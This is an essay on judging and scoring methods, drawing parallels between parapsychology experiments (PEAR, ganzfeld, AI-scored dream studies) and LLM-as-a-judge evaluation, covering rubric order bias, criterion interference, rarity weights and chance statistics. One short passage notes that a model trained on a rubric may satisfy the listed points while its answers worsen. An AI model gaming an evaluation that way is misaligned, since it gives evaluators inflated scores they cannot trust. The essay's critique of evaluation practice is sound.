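PEAR also tried giving rare features more weight, by dividing the credit for each correct answer by the share of places with that answer. Suppose 20% of places are indoors, 50% have people and 80% have no water. For a crowded indoor market with no water, a correct answer is worth 1/0.2 = 5 for being indoors, 2 for people and 1.25 for the lack of water. A description that gets only the indoor setting right scores 5 out of 8.25, or 0.61. One that gets only the people and the lack of water right scores 0.39, even though it has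 more correct answers.

The weighting made little difference. For the 227 formal trials, the average score was 7.2 standard errors above the mismatched baseline with a simple count and 6.8 with the weights.

### A shrinking effect

PEAR's results weakened as the laboratory revised its methods. The table shows the average difference between correct and mismatched scores, in standard deviations of the mismatched scores.

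| Trials | Format | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials that the laboratory coded later | 30 yes-or-no questions | 59 | 0.75 |
| First trials that participants coded themselves | Same | 168 | 0.35 |
| Later trials that participants coded themselves | Same | 109 | 0.12 |
| Four-level trials | 32 questions with four possible answers | 167 | 0.13 |
| Ten-level trials | 30 questions with answers from 0 to 9 | 150 | −0.01 |

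Dunne and Jahn believe that once participants knew the questions, they looked for things that would answer them, and free description turned into something like a multiple-choice test. Early descriptions could run to several pages, but many later ones had only a few phrases, which participants wrote mainly to clarify their answers. Dunne and Jahn also speculate that psychic perception needs uncertainty and that precise measurement suppresses it.

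The pattern has other possible explanations. Dunne and Jahn acknowledge that the questions were based on the early trials, which gave those trials an advantage. More formal scoring can't explain the drop from 0.35 to 0.12, because both sets of trials used the same questions and formulas. Shorter descriptions might explain it, but so might luck, since a gap that large would occur by chance roughly 6 or 7% of the time if the trials were independent. By the final trials, the laboratory had also changed how it paired participants, begun withholding feedback until the end of each five-trial series, and begun comparing descriptions only with places from the same series. If the earlier scores came from a flaw, those changes may have removed it.

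In 1992, George Hansen, Jessica Utts and Betty Markwick published a severe critique of the yes-or-no trials, calling them "some of the poorest quality ESP experiments published in many years". The criticism did not come only from sceptics, since Utts later argued that the SAIC trials supported psychic ability. Dunne and Jahn's own description shows some large departures from the usual safeguards. In 211 of the 336 formal yes-or-no trials, the visitor chose the place instead of drawing it at random. The visitor nearly always knew the participant, and the visitor's own answers to the questions served as the answer key.

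Two friends may get a high score because they answer questions in the same way. If both tend to say yes when unsure, their answers will agree more often than those of strangers, even if the description contains no information. Dunne and Jahn checked for this by comparing each pair's correct matches with mismatches from the same pair, using 29 pairs who had done at least five trials. The overall result hardly changed. This is a good test for shared habits, but it can't rule out shared knowledge about a particular day, such as where the visitor was likely to go. The laboratory also found a smaller effect when visitors chose the places than when it drew them at random, whereas one would expect a larger effect if the visitors' choices had inflated the scores.

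The laboratory replied that none of the complaints compromised its protocols or analysis. The *Bibliography of Remote Viewing* (2010) lists a response that the laboratory's researchers presented at a conference in 1991, before the critique appeared in print, and another published in 1994. In 2003, Dunne and Jahn still dismissed most of the objections as irrelevant or wrong. They also complained that trying to prevent such criticism had led to unnecessary restrictions in the ten-level trials. The effect disappeared in those trials, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say which restriction, if any, was responsible.

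Participants who know the questions pose a similar problem for rubrics. If developers train a model on a rubric, whether their own or a published one, its answers may cover the listed points and little else. The score will rise even if the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Keeping some criteria out of training would help detect this.

### The same formats in AI grading

A single score from 1 to 10 is a holistic rating without decoys. The waterfall's 41 in session 2 looked unimpressive next to the airfield's 40, but a judge who gives one answer a 7 has no other score to compare it with. Pairwise comparison is more like a direct hit, since it records which answer won but not by how much. Ranking several answers keeps more information, and the evaluator can also collect scores.

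A rubric is a form of coded judging. PEAR asked the same questions about every place, so the computer could compare any description with any place using very little computation. Rubrics such as those in ResearchRubrics have different criteria for each prompt. The criteria can therefore cover details such as business cards or drug doses, but the evaluator has to run the judge again to score a response against another prompt's rubric.

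Item-by-item judging is a useful supplement to a rubric because a judge who checks each claim in an answer will find invented facts that no criterion mentions. The rubric lets the judge notice when the answer leaves out something important.

### When the order of the options changes the winner

Zheng and colleagues dealt with order effects in pairwise comparison by running each comparison in both orders. A judge who scores one answer with a rubric has no second answer to swap, but the rubric also has an order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether that order matters in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*.

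The judge saw a description of each score from 1 to 5 and chose the one that best fitted the answer. The researchers put the descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A judge who considered only the content would choose each position 20% of the time. Here are the results for three of the six judges on summaries of news articles.

| Judge | Chose the first option | Chose the last option |
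|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

To test whether the order of the score options affects which answer wins, Xu and colleagues had the judges score four answers to each prompt. They compared the scores given with the options in the usual order, 1 to 5, with the average scores over all ten orders. The top answer differed for 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset.

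Some of those changes may only be broken ties. A judge scoring in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will often give two of four answers the same top score, and averaging ten verdicts will usually separate them. That could help explain why gpt-oss-120b, which showed almost no position preference, still had a different winner for 21 to 38% of prompts. Even so, an evaluator who uses only one order will often name a winner that the same judge wouldn't support in another order.

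Averaging over the ten orders improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and made no clear difference in the other four. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Running the same order ten times gave only 8% of the improvement, so the benefit came from varying the order, not repetition. Telling the judge to ignore the order had no effect. Examples of a very good and a very bad answer reduced the bias by about a third.

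For five of the six judges, position bias was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine. This fits Milton's suspicion about very short and very long scales, although her concern was judges' sensitivity and consistency, not position bias.

Xu and colleagues couldn't afford to test the newest closed models, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown. A team can measure it by shuffling the options on a few hundred of its own cases.

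### Criteria that affect one another

A judge can assess each criterion in a separate call or go through the whole rubric in one pass, which is cheaper. Xu and colleagues found that, in a single pass, moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods directly. On health conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on a criterion under both methods 88.7% of the time, but its verdicts matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. The second figure is about what one would expect from the first. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of matching, all ten will match about 30% of the time.

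Repeating the same evaluation gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time, so these changes weren't random variation. They also became larger as the number of criteria grew. When Qwen3-32B graded answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4, the scores it gave when judging all the criteria in one pass differed from those it gave when judging each separately by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

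In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer about business ethics on each criterion separately. It gave the answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factual support, noting that the idea was accurate but had no citation. When it assessed the criteria together, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2. The changes cancel out, so someone who looked only at the total would miss both.

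The researchers trained the judges, when grading all the criteria in a single pass, to reason about each one as they would if they saw it alone. For Qwen3-8B on the scientific questions, the share of answers with identical verdicts on all criteria rose from 22% to 59%.

Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, and grading each criterion separately isn't always better. On HealthBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts when it graded all the criteria together and 72.9% when it graded them separately. Llama-3.1-8B also did slightly better with the full list, while the two larger Qwen models did slightly better with separate calls. GPT-4.1 can be wrong too, but seeing related criteria may sometimes help a judge understand each one.

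Separate calls are still safer when an evaluator wants to report individual criteria, because the other criteria then can't affect a verdict. If that costs too much, the evaluator can grade all the criteria in one call, in shuffled order, and regrade a sample with separate calls to see how much the verdicts change.

### Should rare criteria count for more?

Milton's rule about rarity would greatly change some rubric scores. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about back pain. Ibuprofen would be dangerous because combining the two drugs increases the risk of bleeding. The shares and weights in this example rubric are invented.

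| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Weight by importance | Weight by rarity | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking ibuprofen | 95% | 5 | 1.05 | met | not met |
| Suggests heat and gentle movement | 50% | 2 | 2 | met | met |
| Says that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect | 10% | 2 | 10 | not met | met |

A criterion's rarity weight is 1 divided by the share of answers that meet it. Weighted by importance, A scores 7 out of 9 (0.78) and B scores 4 out of 9 (0.44). Weighted by rarity, A scores 3.05 out of 13.05 (0.23) and B scores 12 out of 13.05 (0.92).

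Answer B might have explained the problem with paracetamol and then recommended ibuprofen instead. Rarity weighting would reward it for including an unusual fact and barely penalise it for advice that could cause serious bleeding.

The rule fails here because rarity measures how hard something is to match by luck. In a matching task, that is what the evaluator wants to know. If researchers trained a model to recommend chocolate in savoury recipes, reporting that it "recommends chocolate in savoury recipes" is much better evidence than reporting that it is "sometimes too agreeable", which fits many models. But a warning helps a patient just as much when most other answers include it. A criterion may also be rare because it is trivial or because its author made a mistake.

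Any weight based on how rare a failure is changes with the group of answers used to calculate it. Only 5% of answers omit the warning about ibuprofen, so an evaluator using such a weight could subtract 1/0.05 = 20 points from each of them. If models got worse and half of the answers omitted the warning, the penalty would fall to 2 points even though the problem had become more common. The changing weights also make scores from different years hard to compare.

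For a quality task, it is better to have experts weight the criteria by importance, and to fail any answer that misses a vital safety criterion, however well it does on the rest. Rarity is still useful for choosing what to test. A criterion that 95% of answers meet will seldom separate two good systems, so comparing them also requires some harder criteria. The warning about ibuprofen should still stay in the rubric to catch the 5% of answers that leave it out.

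## Calculating whether the result beats chance

Suppose a laboratory runs 40 trials with four items each, and the judge ranks the target first 16 times, second 10 times, third 8 times and fourth 6 times. If the responses contained no information about the target, the judge would be expected to rank it first about ten times. Sixteen is promising, but chance alone often produces more than ten, so the laboratory needs to calculate how often it would produce a result at least this good.

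### Forty trials, two tests

If the laboratory counts direct hits, it can use the binomial test. With *R* items per trial, an empty response has a 1/*R* chance of a hit, and the probability of exactly *h* hits in *N* trials is

C(*N*, *h*) × (1/*R*)^*h* × (1 − 1/*R*)^(*N* − *h*),

where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose which *h* trials are the hits. Adding this up for 16, 17 and so on up to 40 hits gives 0.026. This is the p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by luck. Researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

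Ranks also give credit for near misses. An empty response is equally likely to put the target in any place from 1 to *R*, so its rank has a mean of (*R* + 1)/2 and a variance of (*R*² − 1)/12. Over *N* independent trials, the sum of the ranks has

mean *N*(*R* + 1)/2 and variance *N*(*R*² − 1)/12.

Here the expected sum is 40 × 5/2 = 100 and the variance is 40 × 15/12 = 50, so the standard deviation is about 7.1. The actual sum is 16 + 20 + 24 + 24 = 84. Low ranks are good, so this is 2.26 standard deviations better than chance, and the p-value is about 0.014.

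The ranks give the stronger result because second places outnumbered fourth places. If the counts from first to fourth place had been 16, 4, 8 and 12, the p-value for hits would still be 0.026, but the rank sum would be 96, with a p-value of about 0.31. A laboratory that chooses its test after seeing the ranks can therefore pick the one that gives the stronger result.

A p-value also depends on the number of trials. To compare experiments of different sizes, May and Lantz (1991), in *Target and Sender Dependencies in Anomalous Cognition*, calculate an effect size by dividing the average rank's distance from chance by the standard deviation of a single rank. In the 40-trial example, the effect size is (2.5 − 2.1)/1.12, or 0.36. May and Lantz were planning an experiment at SAIC with ten trials per condition and expected effect sizes of about 0.8, which would give each block of ten an 80% chance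 of a significant result. With an effect size of 0.36, the chance would be about 30%.

### What breaks the formulas

Both tests assume that each trial has its own random draw. If a judge pairs nine transcripts with nine places and uses each place once, the trials affect one another, because someone who gets eight right must get the ninth right too. The average number of correct pairs is still one, but extreme results are more common.

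Puthoff and Targ (1978), in *Standard Remote-Viewing Protocol (Local Targets)*, provide a table for this design. It gives 0.0031 as the probability of exactly five correct pairs out of nine. A test should also include the probability of doing better, which raises the figure to 0.0037. The binomial formula would give 0.0014, making the result look more than twice as unlikely as it is.

Their second table, for sums of ranks, gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000 for Pat Price's score of 16 by chance. The table assumes the nine ranks are independent, so the 1978 protocol sends a different judge to each place. But in the Price series, one analyst ranked the transcripts at all nine places. If a judge avoids ranking the same transcript first twice, the variance of the sum can be up to an eighth larger than the table assumes. This problem matters much less than the dates in the transcripts.

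Drawing targets without replacement distorts the chance calculation more when participants learn the earlier targets, because it then changes the average score expected by chance as well as the spread. Persi Diaconis's *Statistical Problems in ESP Research* (1978) gives the example of someone guessing the cards in a shuffled deck of 52. With no feedback, any strategy gets one card right on average. If the guesser sees each card after guessing it and always names one that is still in the deck, the average is about 4.5. Diaconis could correct for this by subtracting each guess's probability of being right, given what the guesser already knew, but nobody can calculate that probability for a page of free description.

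Sharing a target among several participants causes a different problem, which parapsychologists call the stacking effect. Kennedy gives a simple example in Psi Encyclopedia's *Dealing with the Stacking Effect*. Three people guess one target, which is equally likely to be T1 or T2, and all three say T1 because they have heard that earlier participants got it. All three will be right half the time, but if each had a separate target, they would all be right only one time in eight. The expected hit rate is 50% either way, but the binomial formula assumes the guesses are independent, so it understates the chance of three hits when the target is shared.

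This effect can occur even when people don't talk to each other. The Zenith radio experiment invited listeners to post their guesses about one random sequence of cards. The results were highly significant assuming each listener guessed at random, but people tend to invent similar "random" sequences. When the real sequence happens to resemble a popular guess, thousands of listeners score well at the same time.

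Ratings that must add up to a fixed total are not independent. If a judge divides 100 points among five items, adding 20 to one takes 20 from the others. Formulas that treat the five ratings as independent will give wrong results.

### Drawing the targets again

Researchers can account for all of these dependencies by keeping the responses and verdicts fixed and asking what the result would have been if the draw had come out differently.

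1. Draw new targets in the same way as the original experiment, with the same pool, the same sharing and the same rules about repeats.
2. Recalculate the planned score, whether it uses hits, ranks or ratings.
3. Do this many times. Kennedy suggests 10,000 to 50,000.
4. The p-value is the share of these simulated experiments that score at least as high as the real one.

In Kennedy's three-person example, half of the simulations produce three hits, so the p-value is 0.5, as it should be. The researchers don't need to know how similar the participants' guesses were, because the calculation uses the actual guesses. Ratings with a fixed total cause no difficulty either, because the simulations change only the targets and leave the whole table of ratings as it is.

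Kennedy also describes a stricter version that takes the targets actually used and shuffles them among the responses. It is the natural choice when each target serves as a decoy for the others.

A simpler fix for shared targets is to take a majority vote and count one response per target. This makes the binomial test valid, but it discards near misses and the size of the majority.

The simulation assumes that each response would have been the same if different targets had been drawn. That is false if the participant saw earlier targets and avoided them, or if a remark in a transcript reveals its date. Redrawing the targets corrects the calculation, but it can't remove these cues from the transcripts.

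### Ten dreams and twenty AI analyses

*Future dreams of electric sheep* (Mossbridge, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI-scored experiment that Kennedy discusses. In each dream, co-author Dave Green, a lucid dreamer, tried to look at the target he would receive the next day. After he submitted his report, Chris French, a sceptical colleague, drew the target at random from 478 news stories and events. The experiment had two sets of five dreams. Each target's decoys were the other four targets in its set, so the chance rate was 20%.

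| Judges | Hits in 10 | Binomial probability of at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| Two skilled people | 3 | 32% |
| Ten online workers per dream | 1 | 89% |
| Best AI analyses | 5 | 3.3% |

Only the analysis in the first row was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had committed to it in advance. They reported no significance test for it because the survey software had forced the ratings to total 100. They could have tested it by shuffling the five targets within each set, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 arrangements. If the judges' top choices were all different within each set, 33% of these arrangements have three or more hits, so luck could easily produce this result.

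The same shuffling weakens the AI result. If a model chose five different targets in each set, five or more hits would occur in 5.1% of arrangements, not 3.3%.

The larger problem is that this result was the best of 20 analyses. The researchers used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so a computer can measure how similar two texts are, and ran each model on four combinations of text and pictures. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would reach five hits by luck would be about 49%. They weren't independent, because they all used the same ten dreams, so the true figure is lower, but it is probably well above 3.3%. The researchers could find the true figure by running all 20 analyses on every shuffled arrangement and counting how often the best score reaches five hits.

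Diaconis describes the same problem in a card performance he watched at Harvard in 1972. Onlookers named two cards, the ace of spades and the three of hearts, then turned over cards from a red deck and a blue deck in pairs. When the red three of hearts appeared, the performer, B.D., shouted "Fourteen", and the fourteenth card further down the blue deck was the other three of hearts. But B.D. had never said in advance which outcome he was aiming for, and the audience would also have been impressed if the two threes had appeared together, if the match had come at the fifteenth card, or if an ace had turned up instead. Diaconis calculated that the chance of some success of this kind was better than one in eight.

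Mossbridge and colleagues described the AI analyses as exploratory, said that they had not corrected for the number of tests in this comparison, and called for a confirmatory experiment. Their abstract nevertheless says that the AI methods "offered clear evidence for precognition", a claim that relies mainly on a further analysis of a single dream.

### Are photo captions fair decoys for a news story?

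In that dream, women played backgammon in a large stadium full of spectators. The target was a story about Iranian women's rugby. The researchers compared the dream with 2,707 items: 101 texts and captions from the ten real targets, and 2,606 captions that GPT-4o had written for unrelated photographs. The dream's similarity to its own target was 4.99 standard deviations above average. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers reported a p-value below 0.000012.

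The captions, which describe photographs of objects and scenes, are poor decoys because French could never have drawn one as the target. A dream about women competing before a crowd may resemble almost any news story about people more than it resembles a caption about an object. A high score against the captions could partly reflect this difference between news stories and captions.

It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers report that the other nine real targets, which are fair decoys, also scored much lower. But a target would rank first among ten by luck one time in ten, and this dream was the most striking of ten.

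The pool also limits how small the p-value can be. If French was equally likely to draw any of the 478 stories, he would pick the rugby story about once in 478 draws, however well it fitted the dream. So one trial cannot give a p-value below about 0.002, or 0.02 after correcting for ten dreams. The published figure shows that the score was unusual in a collection made up mostly of captions, and has little to do with the draw. A fair analysis would compare the dream with every story in the pool and see where the rugby story ranked.

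Green may also have avoided the subjects of earlier targets, as Kennedy warned. This was the fifth dream in its set, so he had already seen the other four targets.

### Three chatbots and six paintings

In *Dreaming precognitively* (Scala, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025), five people tried to dream about a famous painting that the researchers would choose afterwards. In other sessions they tried to visualise one while awake. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Mistral Medium 3 each read every report and chose the best match from that session's own set of four paintings. A report counted as a hit if at least two of the three models chose the target.

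The models had instructions to look for connections "even if symbolic". In one example, a dream included brightly coloured clowns and a wedding in a Belle Époque setting. Claude matched the wedding to the couple in Klimt's *The Kiss*, and the clowns' colours to the painting's decoration. *The Kiss* was the target, but a model that interprets dreams this loosely could probably have connected this one to the other paintings too.

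The dream reports scored 8 hits in 28 (28.6%) and the waking reports 4 in 29 (13.8%). Scala and colleagues compared both with 25%, but the two-out-of-three rule changes the chance rate. If the models choose independently and at random, the probability that at least two pick the target is

3 × (¼)² × ¾ + (¼)³ = 15.6%.

If they always agree, they are in effect one judge and the rate is 25%.

| Assumption about the models | Chance rate | Expected hits in 28 | Probability of 8 or more |
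|---|---|---|---|
| They choose independently | 15.6% | 4.4 | 0.06 |
| They always agree | 25% | 7 | 0.40 |

The models' choices determine the exact chance rate. A report has a one-in-four chance of being a hit if at least two models agreed on a painting, and no chance if all three disagreed. So if the models agreed on 80% of the reports, the chance rate was 20%.

This affects the comparison between dreaming and waking. The waking score is close to the 15.6% expected from independent judges, although Scala and colleagues describe it as well below chance. If the waking reports were vaguer, the models may have agreed on them less often, which would lower the hit rate even without any difference in psychic ability. In any case, the dreaming and waking scores do not differ significantly. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.15 in the direction the researchers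 favour.

That test and the probabilities in the table treat the reports as independent, but the 28 dreams shared only six targets. If the models always agreed and matched everyone in a session to the same painting, the standard deviation of the number of hits would be 5.0 instead of 2.3. The true figure depends on how much the matches overlapped. Six draws from four paintings give only 4,096 possible sets of targets, so a computer could score the recorded choices against all of them. This would account for both the shared targets and the voting rule.

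In a second experiment, participants themselves chose among four pictures and were right 11 times in 35. The researchers pooled this with the dream reports from the first experiment and got a p-value of 0.21, which they attributed to low statistical power. Too few trials could hide a small effect, but the results are also what we would expect if there were no effect.

### Fixing the judge and the prompt

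Someone evaluating AI can try 20 analyses in an afternoon. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses a language model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords it, changes the output format and adjusts the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) until one version gives a significant result, then reports only that version. A reader who runs the published prompt on the same model may get the same answer, which would make the result appear to replicate.

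Changing the judge can have a large effect on how leniently answers are graded. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models and several prompt designs on 600 question-and-answer pairs. Design choices rarely affected accuracy, but detailed prompts reduced the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Shifts of that size are much larger than the differences most evaluations are meant to measure.

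A team can develop its prompt on a separate set of pilot cases, then write down the judge's exact version, the prompt, the scoring rule and the main test before grading the real cases. If several prompts seem equally reasonable, it can run them all and report every result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* suggests a stricter approach: researchers preregister the analysis for a model that has not been released yet, so they cannot have already tested the analysis on it. But nobody will know how well the new judge performs until someone checks it against human verdicts.

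The plan should also specify how to count missing verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against lists of ten points. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every point was known. The judge's output was usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. If every missing verdict counts as an error, the rate is 18.3%. Either figure could be appropriate for some purpose, but a team that chooses after seeing both can report an error rate about a quarter as high.

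### Counting questions instead of answers

The stacking effect is common in AI evaluations. If ten models answer the same difficult question, or one model answers five questions about the same document, the results tend to be correlated. The formula for a panel of judges with correlated errors applies here too. If 250 answers come from 50 documents, five from each, and the correlation within a document is 0.3, they are equivalent to 250 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 114, independent answers.

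The usual fix is to resample whole questions. Zhu's 180 usable answers came from 13 questions. Zhu estimated the precision of the error rate by drawing 13 questions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate from all the answers to each question drawn. Over 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results ran from 2.6% to 6.9%. Treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent would give a range of 3.7% to 5.7%, less than half as wide. Three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors, so a different set of questions could easily have given a different rate.

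Clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to wording, resampled its items by source, such as the document each came from, and all its conclusions held. It is easy to cluster by the wrong unit, however. The paper discloses that for two tasks its script had ignored the field recording each item's source, so the intervals labelled as clustered by source were clustered by item.

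Even the corrected methods are unreliable with few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small in this case, and that evaluation sets often have only 2 to 10 sources. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual intervals based on the normal curve for fewer than a few hundred items.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how much p-values from two methods can differ. The test used 1,680 model outputs but only 20 items. One effect, on compliance with harmful requests, had a p-value of 0.025 with the standard test and 0.18 when the researchers resampled whole items. They kept 0.025 as their main result because 99.5% of the resamples showed an effect in the same direction and a few unstable ones had raised the second p-value. Their argument is reasonable,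 but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the main test before seeing both numbers.

An evaluator comparing two systems on a quality task can randomly swap the systems' names, since there are no targets to redraw. For each question, a script either exchanges all of the two systems' scores or leaves them all in place, with equal probability. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a lead would arise if the names made no difference. In a matching task, the evaluator redraws the targets as a parapsychologist would. If 100 reports describe only three trained models, each with one of four hidden behaviours, there are 64 possible draws, and no result can have a p-value below 1/64.

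### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A random draw protects the chance rate from a careless judge, but in a quality task the judge's mistakes affect the score directly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relationship. If a share *θ* of responses is really correct, the judge accepts a share *a* of the correct ones and a share *b* of the incorrect ones, then the share it passes is

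*p* = *θa* + (1 − *θ*)*b*.

An evaluator who knows *a* and *b* can reverse this:

*θ* = (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Zhu's judge accepted 99.9% of the points that an answer contained and 10.4% of those it lacked. It passed 59.7% of the points overall, and the formula recovers the true share: (0.597 − 0.104) / (0.999 − 0.104) = 55.1%. With these error rates, a system that meets 20% of its criteria would appear to meet 28%, while one that meets 90% would appear to meet 91%. The judge's leniency raises the weaker system's score more, which shrinks the gap between the two from 70 points to 63.

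The error rates are themselves estimates. Zhu's interval for wrongly accepted points runs from 5.5% to 15.5%, which alone would put the corrected score between 52% and 57%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to build an interval that includes both this uncertainty and that from the test itself. The correction also assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every system. If the judge favors its own answers, the evaluator needs separate error rates for those.

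Estimating *a* and *b* requires cases with trustworthy verdicts, usually from people. Calculating reliability from the judge's verdicts alone would take less work, and classical test theory, the statistics of exams and questionnaires, has several ways to do it. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have looked just as unreliable, because the figure depended mostly on how Zhu had built the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

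Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient beside the same coefficient calculated from the correct verdicts. Evaluators should also report how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects responses, both overall and for each criterion. In Zhu's data, 5 of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.

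## What the safeguards did to parapsychology's own results

Parapsychologists have scored ganzfeld sessions for about fifty years, and their procedures have become stricter. If the early scores came from creased pictures and careless experimenters, hit rates should have fallen toward 25% as researchers fixed those problems. They fell from about 35% in the first studies to 27% in the 1990s, but then rose to 32%. The reasons are hard to separate because researchers were also changing how they analysed and reported their results.

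### The first 42 studies

In 1985, Ray Hyman published a critical review of 42 ganzfeld studies from 1974 to 1981. Charles Honorton, whose laboratory had run some of them, published a competing analysis in the same journal issue. The best-known account of the debate is a later summary by Bem and Honorton, so it comes from one of the two sides.

Some of Hyman's criticisms concerned analysis. Many researchers calculated several scores, such as hits, ranks and ratings, and some may have reported whichever one was significant. Others may have run a few exploratory trials and called them a study only if they went well. Eight of the 42 studies had fewer than 20 trials, and six of those eight were significant. Small studies should reach significance less often than large ones.

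He also criticized how the sessions were run. Some laboratories gave the receiver the same picture the sender had handled, and some chose targets using poor randomization methods. In one study, the experimenter who dealt with the receiver knew the target, though its participants scored slightly below chance.

Honorton answered the first group of criticisms by applying one test, direct hits, to all 28 studies that allowed it. Twelve were significant at the 5% level, when luck would produce one or two. The average result was equivalent to a 35% hit rate with four items. (Later reviews often give 38%, but some of the studies didn't use four items, so a raw percentage isn't comparable with 25%.)

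To answer the second group, both men checked whether flawed studies had higher scores. They agreed that studies with poor protection against sensory leakage had not done better than the rest. When Honorton dropped the studies that had no duplicate set of pictures, the remaining results were still highly significant. But Hyman found that studies with poor randomisation scored higher, while Honorton found that they didn't. Four outside statisticians and psychologists sided with Honorton.

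This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bem and Honorton acknowledge that no independent rater who was unaware of the results had assessed the flaws, so the debate relied on ratings from people who knew the results. The studies were also small, averaging 30 sessions each, so chance could easily hide a moderate effect of leakage.

### What the two sides agreed

In a 1986 joint communiqué, Hyman and Honorton agreed that the studies showed an overall effect that selective reporting and multiple analysis could not reasonably explain. They still disagreed about whether the effect was evidence of psychic perception, and wrote that "the final verdict awaits the outcome of future experiments" by more researchers under stricter standards.

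The standards included

- strict security against sensory leakage
- tests of the methods for choosing targets and ordering the judging set
- statistical corrections for multiple analyses
- a statement in advance of whether a study was a pilot or a confirmation
- full reports of the procedure, and of which tests the researchers had planned.

The first two protect the judging, and the other three protect the analysis. Because researchers adopted all five together, a later fall in hit rates could be due to either set of safeguards.

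Two years later, the psychologists Monica Harris and Robert Rosenthal wrote a background paper for the National Research Council that estimated the effect of the flaws Hyman and Honorton had identified. Allowing for those flaws, they put the hit rate at about one in three, hardly lower than Honorton's 35%. Hyman chaired the parapsychology subcommittee of the committee that produced the council's report, which did not cite that part of their paper.

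### The automated ganzfeld

Honorton's Princeton laboratory had started its automated experiments in 1983, and they met the standards that he and Hyman later published. The experimenter didn't know which four items were in the set until they appeared on the receiver's screen. Two performers who specialised in fake mind reading, one of them Bem, inspected the system and were satisfied with its security. Bem and Honorton state that the laboratory reported every session.

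The 32% hit rate comes from 106 hits in 329 sessions. It excludes 25 sessions that all used the set with the tidal wave, which the laboratory had picked because receivers had scored well on it before. Receivers scored 64% in those sessions. But the laboratory closed before each clip had been the target equally often, and the most frequent targets were also the clips that receivers tended to choose. Bem and Honorton calculated that this coincidence alone would produce a hit rate of 34%.

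The fall from 35% to 32% suggests that the stricter procedure made little difference, but there were too few sessions to rule out a large one. The 95% confidence interval for the early studies runs from 28% to 43%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of three points, researchers would need about 3,900 sessions under each procedure. The early studies had about 840 and the automated ones 329.

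Critics then found possible leaks in the automated system too. Receivers scored 37% when the target was a film clip and 27% when it was a still picture, so nearly all of the excess over chance came from the clips. Honorton's team reported that in about 80% of the sessions with clips, a very faint trace of the soundtrack had reached the receiver's headphones. Still pictures had no soundtrack, so this leak could help explain the difference. But there was also reason to expect clips to do better without a leak, because early studies that used reels of several pictures had scored higher than those that used single pictures.

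Wiseman, Smith and Kornbrot (1996), in *Exploring possible sender-to-experimenter acoustic leakage in the PRL autoganzfeld experiments*, proposed another possible route for leakage, in which the experimenter heard sound from the sender's room. The experimenter read the receiver's words back to her before she judged the four items. An experimenter who had half heard a cartoon could stress the matching phrases without realising it.

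One could test the headphone explanation by comparing sessions before and after the laboratory fixed the equipment. But the repair overlapped with another change, as Milton and Wiseman (1999) explain in *Does Psi Exist? Lack of Replication of an Anomalous Process of Information Transfer*. Experimenters began helping receivers to choose among the items, which would have made any leak to the experimenter more harmful. Analyses of the existing data gave mixed evidence of leakage. Milton and Wiseman, who were sceptical of the results, concluded that no leak was strong enough to explain them in an "immediately compelling way".

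In his 1995 evaluation, Hyman reports finding in the raw data that receivers scored at chance the first time an item served as a target, and that all the significant success came on its second or later use. The pattern held across experimenters and types of target. He found it after the fact, but he had looked for it deliberately, as an indirect check on the randomisation. According to Hyman, Bem replied that it was another peculiarity of psychic perception.

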